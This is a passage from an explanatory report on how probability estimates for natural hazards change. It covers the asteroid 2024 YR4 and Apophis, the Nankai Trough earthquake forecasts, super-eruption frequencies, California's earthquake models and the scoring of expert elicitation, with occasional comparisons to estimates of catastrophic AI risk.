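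The full moon contributed to the peak in asteroid 2024 YR4's estimated impact odds by making the sky too bright for observing from 9 to 15 February. NASA published odds of 3.1% on 18 February, just after adding two new position measurements, and the European Space Agency (ESA) reached 2.8% the same day. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the odds, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 observing stations contributed a total of 504 observations in under six months.

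This swing is about the size that probability theory predicts. The squared changes in the Earth column add up to roughly 0.0007, and a coherent forecaster who starts at 0.05% should expect that sum to be 0.0005. This history therefore gives no sign of overreaction. It was unusual for the odds to get so high, since an estimate that starts at 0.05% has at most a one in 62 chance of reaching 3.1%. D'Abramo counts hundreds of newly discovered asteroids a year with some possible collision. Most never make the news, and the few that do are mainly those whose odds happened to rise.

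The odds of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose as its odds of hitting Earth fell, because the shrinking range of its possible positions moved off Earth but still included the Moon. The odds of a lunar impact reached 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025, as Knudson reported in *Chances of City-Killer Asteroid Impacting the Moon Raised*. By then the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes, and astronomers did not expect to observe it again until 2028.

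*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how further Webb observations in February 2026 changed the asteroid's predicted path. Measured along one line, the old orbit put the asteroid 269,000 km from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it crossed that line between 257,870 and 260,500 km from Earth, and about 4% of a bell curve with that centre and width falls within this range. The new observations put the asteroid at 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km, which is nearly 28 standard deviations outside the range. The odds of impact dropped to zero, a change that *2024 YR4*, a page kept by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), dates to 5 March 2026.

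The asteroid turned out to be only half a standard deviation from the position predicted using the old orbit. The earlier calculation was therefore good, and 4% was a fair summary of what astronomers knew at the time.

### Apophis, Bennu and 1950 DA

The closest precedent is Apophis, an asteroid about 335 metres across. In December 2004 its odds of hitting Earth in 2029 started at 0.02%, according to *NEOviz* (2024), and peaked at 2.7% on 27 December. Micheli and colleagues recount that astronomers searched an archive and found images of Apophis from three months before its discovery, which extended the record of its motion far enough to rule out the collision. Astronomers also searched images from 2012, 2016 and 2020 for 2024 YR4 but didn't find it, so they had to keep observing.

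Very small forces matter more to impact odds in the distant future because they have longer to act. A spinning asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat in another direction, and the recoil, known as the Yarkovsky effect, slowly shifts its orbit. De Wit and colleagues calculated that this effect adds only 5% to the uncertainty about 2024 YR4 in 2032. It matters far more for Bennu and 1950 DA, whose most likely impact dates are in 2182 and 2880 respectively. Their odds depend on how each asteroid spins and sheds heat as well as on its observed position.

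An earlier estimate gave Bennu a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth by 2200. In 2021, after a NASA spacecraft had studied the asteroid at close range, the published estimate was 1 in 1,750 by 2300. Part of the increase comes from the longer period. For 1950 DA, astronomers estimated odds of up to 1 in 300 in 2002 and later lowered them to well under 1 in 1,000. Neither asteroid's odds are likely to drop to near zero within a week, because a single night of observations can't determine where it will be centuries from now.

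### Were these false alarms?

The impact odds for Apophis and 2024 YR4 may have been calibrated even though both asteroids will miss on the dates that caused the alerts. If such odds are calibrated, then out of many asteroids whose odds reach 3%, only about one in 33 should hit.

An asteroid whose impact odds reach 3% may still hit, but one whose odds peak at 3% will miss, because an impactor's odds pass 3% on the way to 100%. A list of asteroids whose odds peaked below 100% will therefore contain only false alarms, however good the calculations were.

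Borzych counts two objects in 25 years, Apophis and 2024 YR4, that reached level 3 or higher on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate impact threats. If each had a 3% chance of hitting, the probability that both would miss was 94%. We would therefore expect two misses whether the odds were calibrated or badly inflated. Adding the Moon at 4.3% and the Mars case, where the odds had earlier stood at 2.2%, only lowers the probability of no hits to about 88%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit, astronomers would need 99 asteroids that reached 3%. At two every 25 years, that would take more than 1,200 years. Borzych expects new telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects, which might shorten the wait to about a century.

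Simulations don't easily fill the gap. In *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014), about 30% of the simulated asteroids that passed close to Earth had an impact probability above one in a million at some point, but no asteroid's probability ever exceeded 3%.

D'Abramo thinks a better guide than an asteroid's estimated odds of impact is the rate at which asteroids of its size hit Earth, divided by the rate at which monitoring systems list asteroids of that size as possible threats. For Apophis this gives less than one in a million, which he says would have suggested from the start that it would probably miss. But this method averages over every listed asteroid, and one with odds of 1 in 38 is far from typical. The right comparison is with others that reached similar odds, and there are hardly any.

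Base rates can still test the odds without waiting for an impact. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) puts the average time between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% impact probability hits, alerts at that level should come about once every 50 years. One alert in 25 years is consistent with this, especially since surveys look decades ahead and should find a cluster of possible threats early on.

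Apophis fits less well. By a formula D'Abramo gives, asteroids of its size hit about once in 57,000 years, so a 2.7% alert for one should come roughly once in 1,500 years. Either inflated odds or chance could explain why astronomers saw one so soon. Chance is the more likely explanation because Apophis will in fact pass closer to Earth than some satellites in 2029.

### Why the odds settle

Asteroid impact odds converge quickly partly because they concern a fixed physical fact. Unless someone deflects 2024 YR4, gravity will determine its position in December 2032, regardless of forecasts or public reaction. An estimate of catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, has to account for what developers and governments will do, which may depend on the estimates themselves.

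Astronomers also agree on the model they use, the laws of motion. On 18 February 2025, the three main monitoring centres, working separately, put the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The centres evaluate the observations somewhat differently, but all three estimates soon fell together. Expert estimates of AI risk, by contrast, can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

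Asteroid impact odds also depend on assumptions when there are very few observations. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) reconstructs the odds for 2008 TC3, an asteroid a few metres wide that hit Earth about 20 hours after its discovery. Based on four positions measured over 43 minutes, the odds ranged from 0.35% to 67%, depending on the assumed size of the measurement errors and on which orbits the analyst considered likely in advance. With three more positions and less than an hour of further observation, the odds were between 96% and 100% under every set of assumptions. *Collision Probability Analysis of 2024 YR4* proposes including the known population of asteroids in the calculation. This would matter most in the first hours, before the observations outweigh the analyst's assumptions.

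Those three extra positions cost little to obtain, as did most of the measurements that cleared 2024 YR4, because the telescopes already existed. Still, the alert lasted longer than necessary. Borzych cites the radar astronomer Lance Benner's view that observations from the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would probably have allowed the asteroid to be removed from the risk list early on. Arecibo had collapsed in December 2020. The only other suitable radar could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December 2024, when its impact odds were just becoming high enough to attract attention.

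## Earthquakes, eruptions and floods: revision when the model changes

Seismologists, unlike astronomers tracking an asteroid, do not agree on one model of when a fault will break, so their estimates can change greatly without any new observation. In September 2025, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee withdrew its estimate of about an 80% chance of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough within 30 years. It published two ranges instead, 60% to over 90% and 20% to 50%. The committee had changed how it calculated the odds, though no great earthquake had struck there since 1946. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend even more on the choice of model, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

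### From a short record to a probability

The Nankai Trough is an undersea trench off southern Japan, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Historians know of nine great earthquakes there since 684, with magnitudes of roughly 8 to 9. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), which summarizes the committee's revision, treats the list as complete only from 1361. That leaves six earthquakes, in 1361, 1498, 1605, 1707, 1854 and 1946. The five gaps between them range from 91 to 147 years and average 117.

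Including the 1605 earthquake in even this short list is a judgement. It caused a large tsunami but little shaking, so it may have broken a different part of the plate boundary from the others. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's committee draft *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）の一部改訂について（案）* (2025) gives the average gap between earthquakes as 146 years if the 1605 one is excluded.

Seismologists need a recurrence model to turn the gaps between earthquakes into a probability. This is a rule for how the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one. The simplest rule is that earthquakes happen at random at a constant rate. With an average gap of 117 years, the chance of at least one earthquake in any 30 years is 23%, however long ago the last one was.

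A renewal model assumes instead that strain builds up after each earthquake, so the chance of another starts near zero and grows. The committee uses the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, which has two inputs, the average gap between earthquakes and a measure of how much the gaps vary. If the average gap is 117 years, the standard deviation is a fifth of that, and 79 years have passed since the last earthquake, the chance of another in the next 30 years is about 37%.

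The committee's old figure came from a third method, the time-predictable model. It assumes that a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one takes longer to arrive. The 1946 earthquake was relatively small, which shortened the expected gap to 88 years. Putting 88 years into the same BPT formula gives a probability of 82%.

| Model | Expected gap | Chance within 30 years of January 2025 |
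|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 117 years | 23% |
| BPT with the average gap | 117 years | 37% |
| BPT with a shorter gap after a small earthquake | 88 years | 82% |

A new earthquake would have changed the inputs much less than the choice of model does. An earthquake at the start of 2025 would have shortened the average gap from 117 years to 111, while switching from the second model to the third shortens it by 29 years.

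Five gaps are too few to show which model is right, so a panel of experts has to decide. The panel can pick one model, publish several answers side by side, or combine them in a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a choice between assumptions, and each path through it gives a complete forecast. The published figure is an average of these forecasts, weighted by how plausible the experts find the choices along each path.

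### Two answers for the Nankai Trough

The committee first published probabilities for the trough in 2001, when it treated the two halves separately and gave them about 50% and 40%. In 2013 it gave a single figure of 60–70% for the whole trough, which rose to 70–80% by 2018 and about 80% in January 2025. The passing of time explains the rise after 2013. The estimate always covers the next 30 years, and in a renewal model each year without an earthquake makes one in that window more likely.

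Rounding exaggerated the last increase. The Express Tribune's *Japan megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025) reported that the calculated range had gone from 74–81% to 75–82%. Rounded to the nearest ten, that is a change from 70–80% to 80%. The Japan Meteorological Agency explained to the public in *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) that the danger had not suddenly increased.

The 80% figure depended on records from Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku where the ground rises in each great earthquake. Under the time-predictable model, the wait for the next earthquake should be proportional to this uplift. The committee's latest estimates put the uplift at 1.83 metres in 1707 and 1.13 metres in 1854. The waits that followed were 147 and 91 years, or about 80 years per metre in both cases. The uplift in 1946 was 1.02 metres, which would mean a wait of about 82 years, and 79 had already passed by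 January 2025.

The old calculation treated the uplifts as exact. Critics objected that the historical documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*. In 2024, Hashimoto and colleagues published an estimate of the 1707 uplift with a margin of error, and the committee then re-examined all three earthquakes. It now gives standard deviations of about half a metre for 1707 and 1854, and 6 centimetres for 1946.

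An error of half a metre in the uplift changes the forecast a lot. Suppose a seismologist calculates the years per metre of uplift from the 1707 earthquake alone. The expected wait after 1946 is then 64 years, until about 2010, if the true uplift was one standard deviation above the estimate, and 114 years, until about 2060, if it was one standard deviation below.

The old method was also inconsistent. It calculated the expected gap between earthquakes with the time-predictable model, in which earthquakes release different amounts of strain, then put that gap into a BPT model in which they all release the same amount. The committee replaced this with a "slip-size-dependent" BPT model, which allows the amounts to differ throughout. According to the STAR-E Project's *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025), the new model builds on statistical papers from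 2002 and 2011, so the ideas were available long before they affected the official number.

The committee ran the calculation 100,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and published a range that contains 70% of the results, from 60% to over 90%. The second range, 20–50%, ignores the uplift and uses only the gaps between earthquakes since 1361, as the committee does for most other offshore earthquakes. The committee says there is not yet a scientific way to determine which model is better. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, warns against merging the two into one range of 20% to over 90%. It adds that nobody had found new signs in the Earth's crust that the danger had risen or fallen.

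The committee had already calculated the lower range, 10–30%, in 2013 from the gaps between earthquakes alone, but it printed that range only in the explanatory notes and did not update it each year. It put the time-predictable figure in the main text because the 2001 edition had used that model, without judging it scientifically superior. After objections from experts and questions in parliament, the committee put both figures in the main text in 2025. The headline figure had therefore stayed steady for twelve years while the report's models gave widely different probabilities. A stable series of AI risk estimates could hide a similar disagreement if each update keeps the same framework.

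The committee assigns both 30-year ranges to its top danger category, so officials did not have to change their plans. That category starts at 26%, and part of the lower range falls below it. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2026) left both ranges unchanged in a routine update.

### How often super-eruptions happen

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, which makes it magnitude 8 on the scale volcanologists use. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, identified 42 eruptions of this size in the past 36 million years. They put the chance of another at 1% over the next 460 to 7,200 years, which corresponds to a return period, or average time between eruptions, of 45,000 to 714,000 years. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for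 large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated a return period of 17,000 years, well below the earlier range, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

The estimates differ mainly because the studies treated missing eruptions differently. Erosion destroys old deposits and burial hides them, so a count over 36 million years underestimates how often volcanoes erupt. Rougier and colleagues looked only at the past 100,000 years. For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, they went back only as far as the records seemed complete, about 2,000 years for most of them.

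They then fitted a smooth curve to the frequency of all eruptions from magnitude 4.5 upwards and used it to estimate how often magnitude 8 eruptions occur. The known record contains only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5. Judging by the other sizes, there should be about three times as many, so they suggest that volcanologists have yet to identify perhaps eight. The 17,000-year figure therefore depends heavily on the frequency of smaller eruptions.

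The same paper made magnitude 7 eruptions look rarer. Sheldrake and Caricchi had used the same version of the database and estimated a return period of about 420 years, while Rougier and colleagues estimated 1,200. Rougier's team suspects that rounding explains part of the difference. Recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers, which suggests that volcanologists often record an eruption of 6.8 as 7. A group of all eruptions recorded between 7 and 8 will then include some that were smaller than 7. Rougier's team instead grouped magnitudes from 6.5 to 7.5, so that an eruption rounded from 6.8 to 7 stayed in the same group.

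The super-eruption estimate depends on the largest eruptions belonging on the same curve as the rest. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, found that extending their own model above magnitude 8 implied a maximum size much smaller than eruptions known to have happened. They concluded that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. In the later paper, Sparks and his co-authors accept that their approach would be inappropriate if super-eruptions work in a fundamentally different way.

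Ice cores provide a partly independent check, because large eruptions leave sulphate in polar ice. *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) used an Antarctic core and found that the rate of eruptions was nearly constant. This supports Rougier and colleagues' decision to treat the rate as constant over 100,000 years. But the core contains only 75 sulphate layers big enough to suggest magnitude 7 or more, about one every 2,700 years, which is less than half the rate that Rougier and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough, since the amount of sulphate also depends on the volcano's location and how much sulphur it released. Still, it gives no support for raising the estimated frequency of very large eruptions.

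### California's connected faults

In 2015, scientists replaced California's official earthquake forecast, UCERF2, with a new one, UCERF3. The United States Geological Survey, in USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015), reported that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within 30 years had risen from 4.7% to 7.0%. Meanwhile, earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 had become less frequent, from one every 4.8 years to one every 6.3. (USGS puts that fall at about 30%, but the two intervals imply 24%.)

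Both changes come mainly from one new assumption, that an earthquake can spread from one fault to another. Plate movement supplies a limited amount of slip for earthquakes to release. UCERF2 mostly confined each earthquake to a fixed segment of a fault, so it released the slip in more medium-sized earthquakes than California had actually experienced. When ruptures can join up, more of the slip goes into a few very large earthquakes. *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, by Field, Biasi and colleagues, gives an example from the San Andreas fault along the San Francisco peninsula. UCERF2 had six different sizes of rupture passing through that part of the fault, and UCERF3 has more than 49,000.

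Estimates for some individual faults changed much more than the estimate for the state as a whole. The 30-year chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake roughly tripled on the Calaveras fault, where UCERF2 had allowed few ruptures above magnitude 6.5. On the San Jacinto fault, it fell to about a third of its earlier value. In the new model, larger ruptures there use up much of the slip that had gone into earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7, and the scientists had also lowered their estimate of how fast the fault moves.

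The forecasts also depended on the experts' confidence in different theories. *Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 2 (UCERF 2)* describes a logic tree with 480 branches, and UCERF3 has 5,760. The UCERF2 panel gave 30% weight to a model that extended the recent lull in California's earthquakes into the future. The UCERF3 panel dropped that model after a later analysis found a significant lull in only three small regions. The UCERF3 panel also raised the total weight on theories in which strain builds up between earthquakes from 63% to 80%.

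The Coachella section of the San Andreas fault, in southern California, shows the effect of the new weights. The last large earthquake there was long ago, so allowing for built-up strain raises the estimated probability of another. It multiplied the probability by 1.43 in UCERF2 and by 1.86 in UCERF3. Field and colleagues calculate that the UCERF3 figure would have been 1.46 with the old weights, so nearly all of the increase from UCERF2 came from the experts placing more trust in a theory they already had.

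### Shaking in New Zealand and rain in Houston

New Zealand's 2022 national seismic hazard model raised the estimated shaking hazard by about half on average. The estimate hardly changed in some places and more than doubled in others. As in California, much of the change came from new ways of modelling earthquakes and the shaking they cause.

In Houston, new data mattered more. In 2018 the American weather agency NOAA published its Atlas 14 rainfall estimates for Texas, replacing figures about half a century old. The additional years of measurements included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded the city in 2017. The estimated amount of rain with a 1% chance of falling in 24 hours in any given year rose from about 13 inches to about 18.

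That is an increase of about 40% in the depth of the "100-year" storm. The estimated frequency of 13 inches of rain rose by a factor of about four, because that amount went from a 100-year storm to roughly a 25-year one. The size of the revision therefore depends on whether one holds the probability or the rainfall constant.

### Revisions compared with the stated uncertainty

The table gives each revision as the ratio of the new estimate to the old, with ranges in brackets. For California, the ranges run from the lowest branch of the logic tree to the highest.

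| Estimate | Old | New | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai earthquake within 30 years, using uplift | 80% (75–82%) | 60% to over 90% | 0.75 to at most 1.25 |
| The same, using gaps alone | 80% (75–82%) | 20–50% | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Yearly rate of super-eruptions | 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 714,000 | 1 in 17,000 (1 in 5,200 to 1 in 48,000) | 2.6 to 42 |
| California, magnitude 8 or more within 30 years | 4.7% | 7.0% (0–32%) | 1.5 |
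| San Francisco area, magnitude 7.5 or more within 30 years | 12% | 20% (5–43%) | 1.6 |
| Los Angeles area, magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years | 80% | 60% (28–92%) | 0.76 |
| New Zealand, average shaking hazard | | | about 1.5 |
| Houston, 100-year rainfall in 24 hours | 13 inches | 18 inches | 1.4 |

For the Nankai Trough, the old range of 75–82% came from trying two values for how much the gaps between earthquakes vary. It assumed the time-predictable model was right, so it gave no indication that the answer could be between 20% and 50%. The earlier range for super-eruptions was enormous and still missed the later best estimate. A range calculated within one model shows how far the answer could move if that model is right. The spread between the models experts already take seriously is a better guide to how far it could move if they change the model.

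The California ranges were much wider because the panel had deliberately included competing assumptions. Learning more about how faults connect also made the experts less certain about the size of the danger. Field and colleagues note that most of the changes from UCERF2 are small compared with the uncertainty in UCERF3, which is greater than in UCERF2.

### The earthquake that came eleven years late

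Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985, seismologists forecast that the next one would come around 1988, with about 95% confidence that it would happen before 1993. They installed many instruments in the area to record it, but it did not come until September 2004.

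The gaps between earthquakes look less regular than the forecast implied, because the last two before it were 12 and 32 years. The forecasters had treated the 1934 earthquake as an early arrival in an otherwise regular cycle, which made the cycle look more precise. If they had assumed that earthquakes arrive at random, once every 22 years on average, they would have given only about a 31% chance of one in the eight years before 1993. Under that assumption, a gap of 38 years or more, like the one that ended in 2004, has a probability of about one in six.

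The failure was therefore strong evidence against the regular cycle. Suppose a seismologist in 1985 was 90% confident in the cycle and gave a 10% probability to earthquakes occurring at random. The chance of no earthquake before 1993 was 5% under the first model and 69% under the second. When none had occurred by 1993, her confidence in the cycle should have fallen to about 39%. Her overall forecast for the following years should also have changed sharply, even though her only new evidence was eight years without an earthquake.

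### When a surprise should change the map

Seth Stein, Bruce Spencer and Edward Brooks address the problem of revising earthquake hazard maps in *Bayes and BOGSAT* (2015). When an earthquake shakes a place harder than the map predicted, the mapmakers can treat it as a rare event that the map allowed for, or conclude that the map was wrong. Stein and his colleagues compare this to deciding whether to keep believing a coin is fair after it lands heads several times in a row.

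How much a new observation should change an estimate depends on how much evidence there was beforehand. Suppose a coin lands heads four times in a row. Someone whose belief that the coin is fair carries as much weight as 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads, should now put the chance of heads at 54/104, or 52%. If that belief carries only as much weight as four earlier tosses, the answer is 6/8, or 75%. Likewise, on a fault with 20 known earthquakes in 4,000 years, another earthquake next year would raise the estimated rate by 5%. On a fault with one known earthquake in 200 years, another would double the estimated rate.

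Looking at many places together also helps to show whether a hazard map is wrong. Building codes draw on a common kind of map that shows the level of shaking each place has a 2% chance of exceeding within 50 years. If the map is right and a hundred towns are far enough apart to be independent, an average of two will exceed their mapped level in that time, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Looking only at the towns that did would make a correct map seem wrong. If ten of the hundred exceeded it, that would be a good reason to revise the map, though ten neighbouring towns shaken by the same earthquake count as little more than one.

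Forecasters can't attribute a missed event to chance if their model had ruled it out. The Japanese committee's assessments had not included the kind of magnitude 9 earthquake that struck off north-eastern Japan in March 2011. In response, the committee reviewed its methods for all offshore earthquakes. This led to the 2013 edition of the Nankai assessment, in which it began to allow for a much wider variety of earthquakes.

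Stein and colleagues also warn that a new map may describe past earthquakes better without predicting future ones better. Mapmakers can always account for the last surprise earthquake by raising the hazard where it struck. Panels often settle such questions by a method jokingly called BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Bayes' rule can't replace the panel, since someone still has to say how confident they were in the old map, but using it requires the panel to state that confidence and apply it consistently.

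### Estimates that barely changed

These examples are all well known because the estimates changed, so typical hazard estimates change less than these did. When the model stays the same, most official figures hardly change. In its January 2026 update, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion recalculated 15 published 30-year probabilities for offshore earthquakes, including both Nankai ranges, and 13 stayed the same. One of the other two, for an area off the Nemuro peninsula in the north, rose from about 80% to about 90%, but the unrounded figures were 84% and 85%.

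A new model can leave much of a forecast unchanged. Field (2015), in *UCERF3*, says the new California results mostly confirm earlier findings. His larger paper with colleagues compares 30 probabilities from UCERF2 and UCERF3, covering six magnitude thresholds in five overlapping regions. In 18 of them, the new figure is within 10% of the old one, but nine of those started at 94% or higher and had almost no room to rise. Of the 21 probabilities outside that group of nine, nine stayed within 10% and twelve changed by more.

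The estimates changed most for the largest earthquakes, which are the rarest in the record. All five probabilities for magnitude 8 or more rose by between 41% and 151%.

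## How expert elicitation has held up

Earthquake and volcano forecasters use expert judgement to choose between models. Where no adequate model exists, analysts ask experts for the answer itself, usually as a probability or a range. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt to standardise this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 found big differences of opinion among its experts. A year later the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities. It dropped them within a few years because nobody had validated them, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

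Researchers have since checked many experts' answers against the truth, and in a few fields they have asked the same question again years later. The first kind of check measures accuracy and the second measures stability, which are separate properties. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each estimate only on the latest piece. Her probabilities are well calibrated, because each is right given the evidence she used, but they never stabilize.

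### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method of checking experts in the late 1980s that he called the classical model. Alongside the questions that need answering, the analyst asks each expert about ten "seed" questions from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. In a study for America's public health agency, one seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

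For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The outer two form her 90% range. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst finds the share that each interval actually contains and calculates

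2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the actual share in an interval and p is the share that should be there. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. A standard statistical table (for the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts it into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. That probability is her accuracy score.

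An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, Σ p ln(p/g), where g is the share of the plausible scale that an interval takes up. This score rises as her ranges narrow. Her weight in the panel is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table shows this for two imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions. For simplicity, each gives the same range on every question, on a scale from 0 to 100 with a middle value of 50.

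| | Hana | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 25 to 75 | 40 to 60 |
| True values below the range | 1 | 2 |
| True values in the lower half of the range | 4 | 3 |
| True values in the upper half of the range | 5 | 2 |
| True values above the range | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

Half of the true values fell outside Ivo's ranges, even though his ranges look more useful. If Hana now puts the chance of a river rising above a town's flood wall at 10% and Ivo puts it at 1%, the combined answer is 5.5% with equal weights and 9.5% with these weights. Many analysts also drop anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff, often 0.05, which would leave only Hana's 10%.

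Ivo could not have made up for his low accuracy score by narrowing his ranges further. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. He also concedes that ten seed questions can reveal only large differences between experts.

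### Ranges that miss too often

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, it typically does so only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, which offset the advantage.

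Professional studies have found similar results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi pooled 49 studies that used the classical model, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. Roughly 400 of the experts, about three-quarters, had accuracy scores below 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, only about 27 should have scored that low. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, re-scored 6,864 individual answers from the same studies and found that far too many true values fell at the extremes of the experts' distributions or outside them. Some of their alternative tests were more lenient, but 38% of the experts failed even the most lenient one.

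Cooke notes in *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* (Resources, 2016) that experts who give narrower ranges tend to be less accurate. This correlation is weaker among the more accurate experts.

These failures matter most for unlikely outcomes. If half of all true values fall outside experts' 90% ranges, split evenly between the two sides, then 25% of true values exceed the top of the range, an outcome to which experts gave a 5% chance. This does not justify raising a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe to 25%, because the seed questions ask for quantities, such as a number of samples, and someone who gives too narrow a range for a quantity may still overestimate the chance of a single dramatic event. The results do show that expertise in a subject does not guarantee skill at judging one's own uncertainty about it.

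### The dispute over weighting

If some experts are reliably better than others, giving them more weight should improve the combined answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that it did so in 32 of 33 studies when they scored the combination on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Reusing those questions favours the weighted combination. It would be better to score it on the questions the experts were hired to answer, but those answers rarely become known in time, so researchers instead hold back some of the seed questions when setting the weights and use them for scoring.

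Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, held back one question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights without it, and checked the weighted answer to that question. Weighting beat a plain average in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, then to 40 and found none.

Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the tail she removed. Removing a head likewise lowers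 the combined chance of heads to 32%. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it also shows a weakness in the weights, since a single answer can change them so much.

Later tests hold back larger groups of questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger collection of 49 studies, it did better in 42. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

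However, the score on which weighted combinations win is again accuracy multiplied by information, and most of their gain comes from information. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, weighted combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.43, against 0.54 for plain averages. A perfect forecaster would average 0.5, so both are respectable. Weighting mainly produces narrower ranges, with slightly lower accuracy. This helps an engineer who has to choose the height of a sea wall, but is less useful to someone whose main concern is to avoid being surprised by an extreme outcome.

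Researchers also disagree about whether experts differ enough to make weighting worthwhile. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about five thousand 90% ranges and found significant differences between experts in the same study, which they took as support for weighting. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that the differences between experts were smaller than those due to the questions or to chance, so they doubted that seed questions would help much in picking out good experts.

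Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether the differences in accuracy between experts were just luck. For each of the 49 panels, they created a thousand scrambled versions in which each imaginary expert's answers came from randomly chosen real experts. If the differences were just luck, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49, the average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, when chance would produce two or three such cases. They estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Some experts do seem to be persistently better, though Cooke, who invented the elicitation method, also co-wrote the most favourable evaluations of it.

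The method of combining experts' answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' median estimates was 533, well over twice the true figure. Averaging their whole probability distributions gave a median close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted. Across the pooled studies, averaging medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as averaging whole distributions with equal weights.

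None of this shows how well the method would work for AI catastrophe. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement suits quantities that someone could measure in principle, in fields where related measurements exist. They warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. A panel of AI experts could answer seed questions about next year's models or investment, but those who did well might still estimate the risk of extinction poorly. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, pooling their opinions and following an elicitation technique all increase confidence in a safety analysis, and they question whether that confidence is justified.

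### Errors larger than the stated margin

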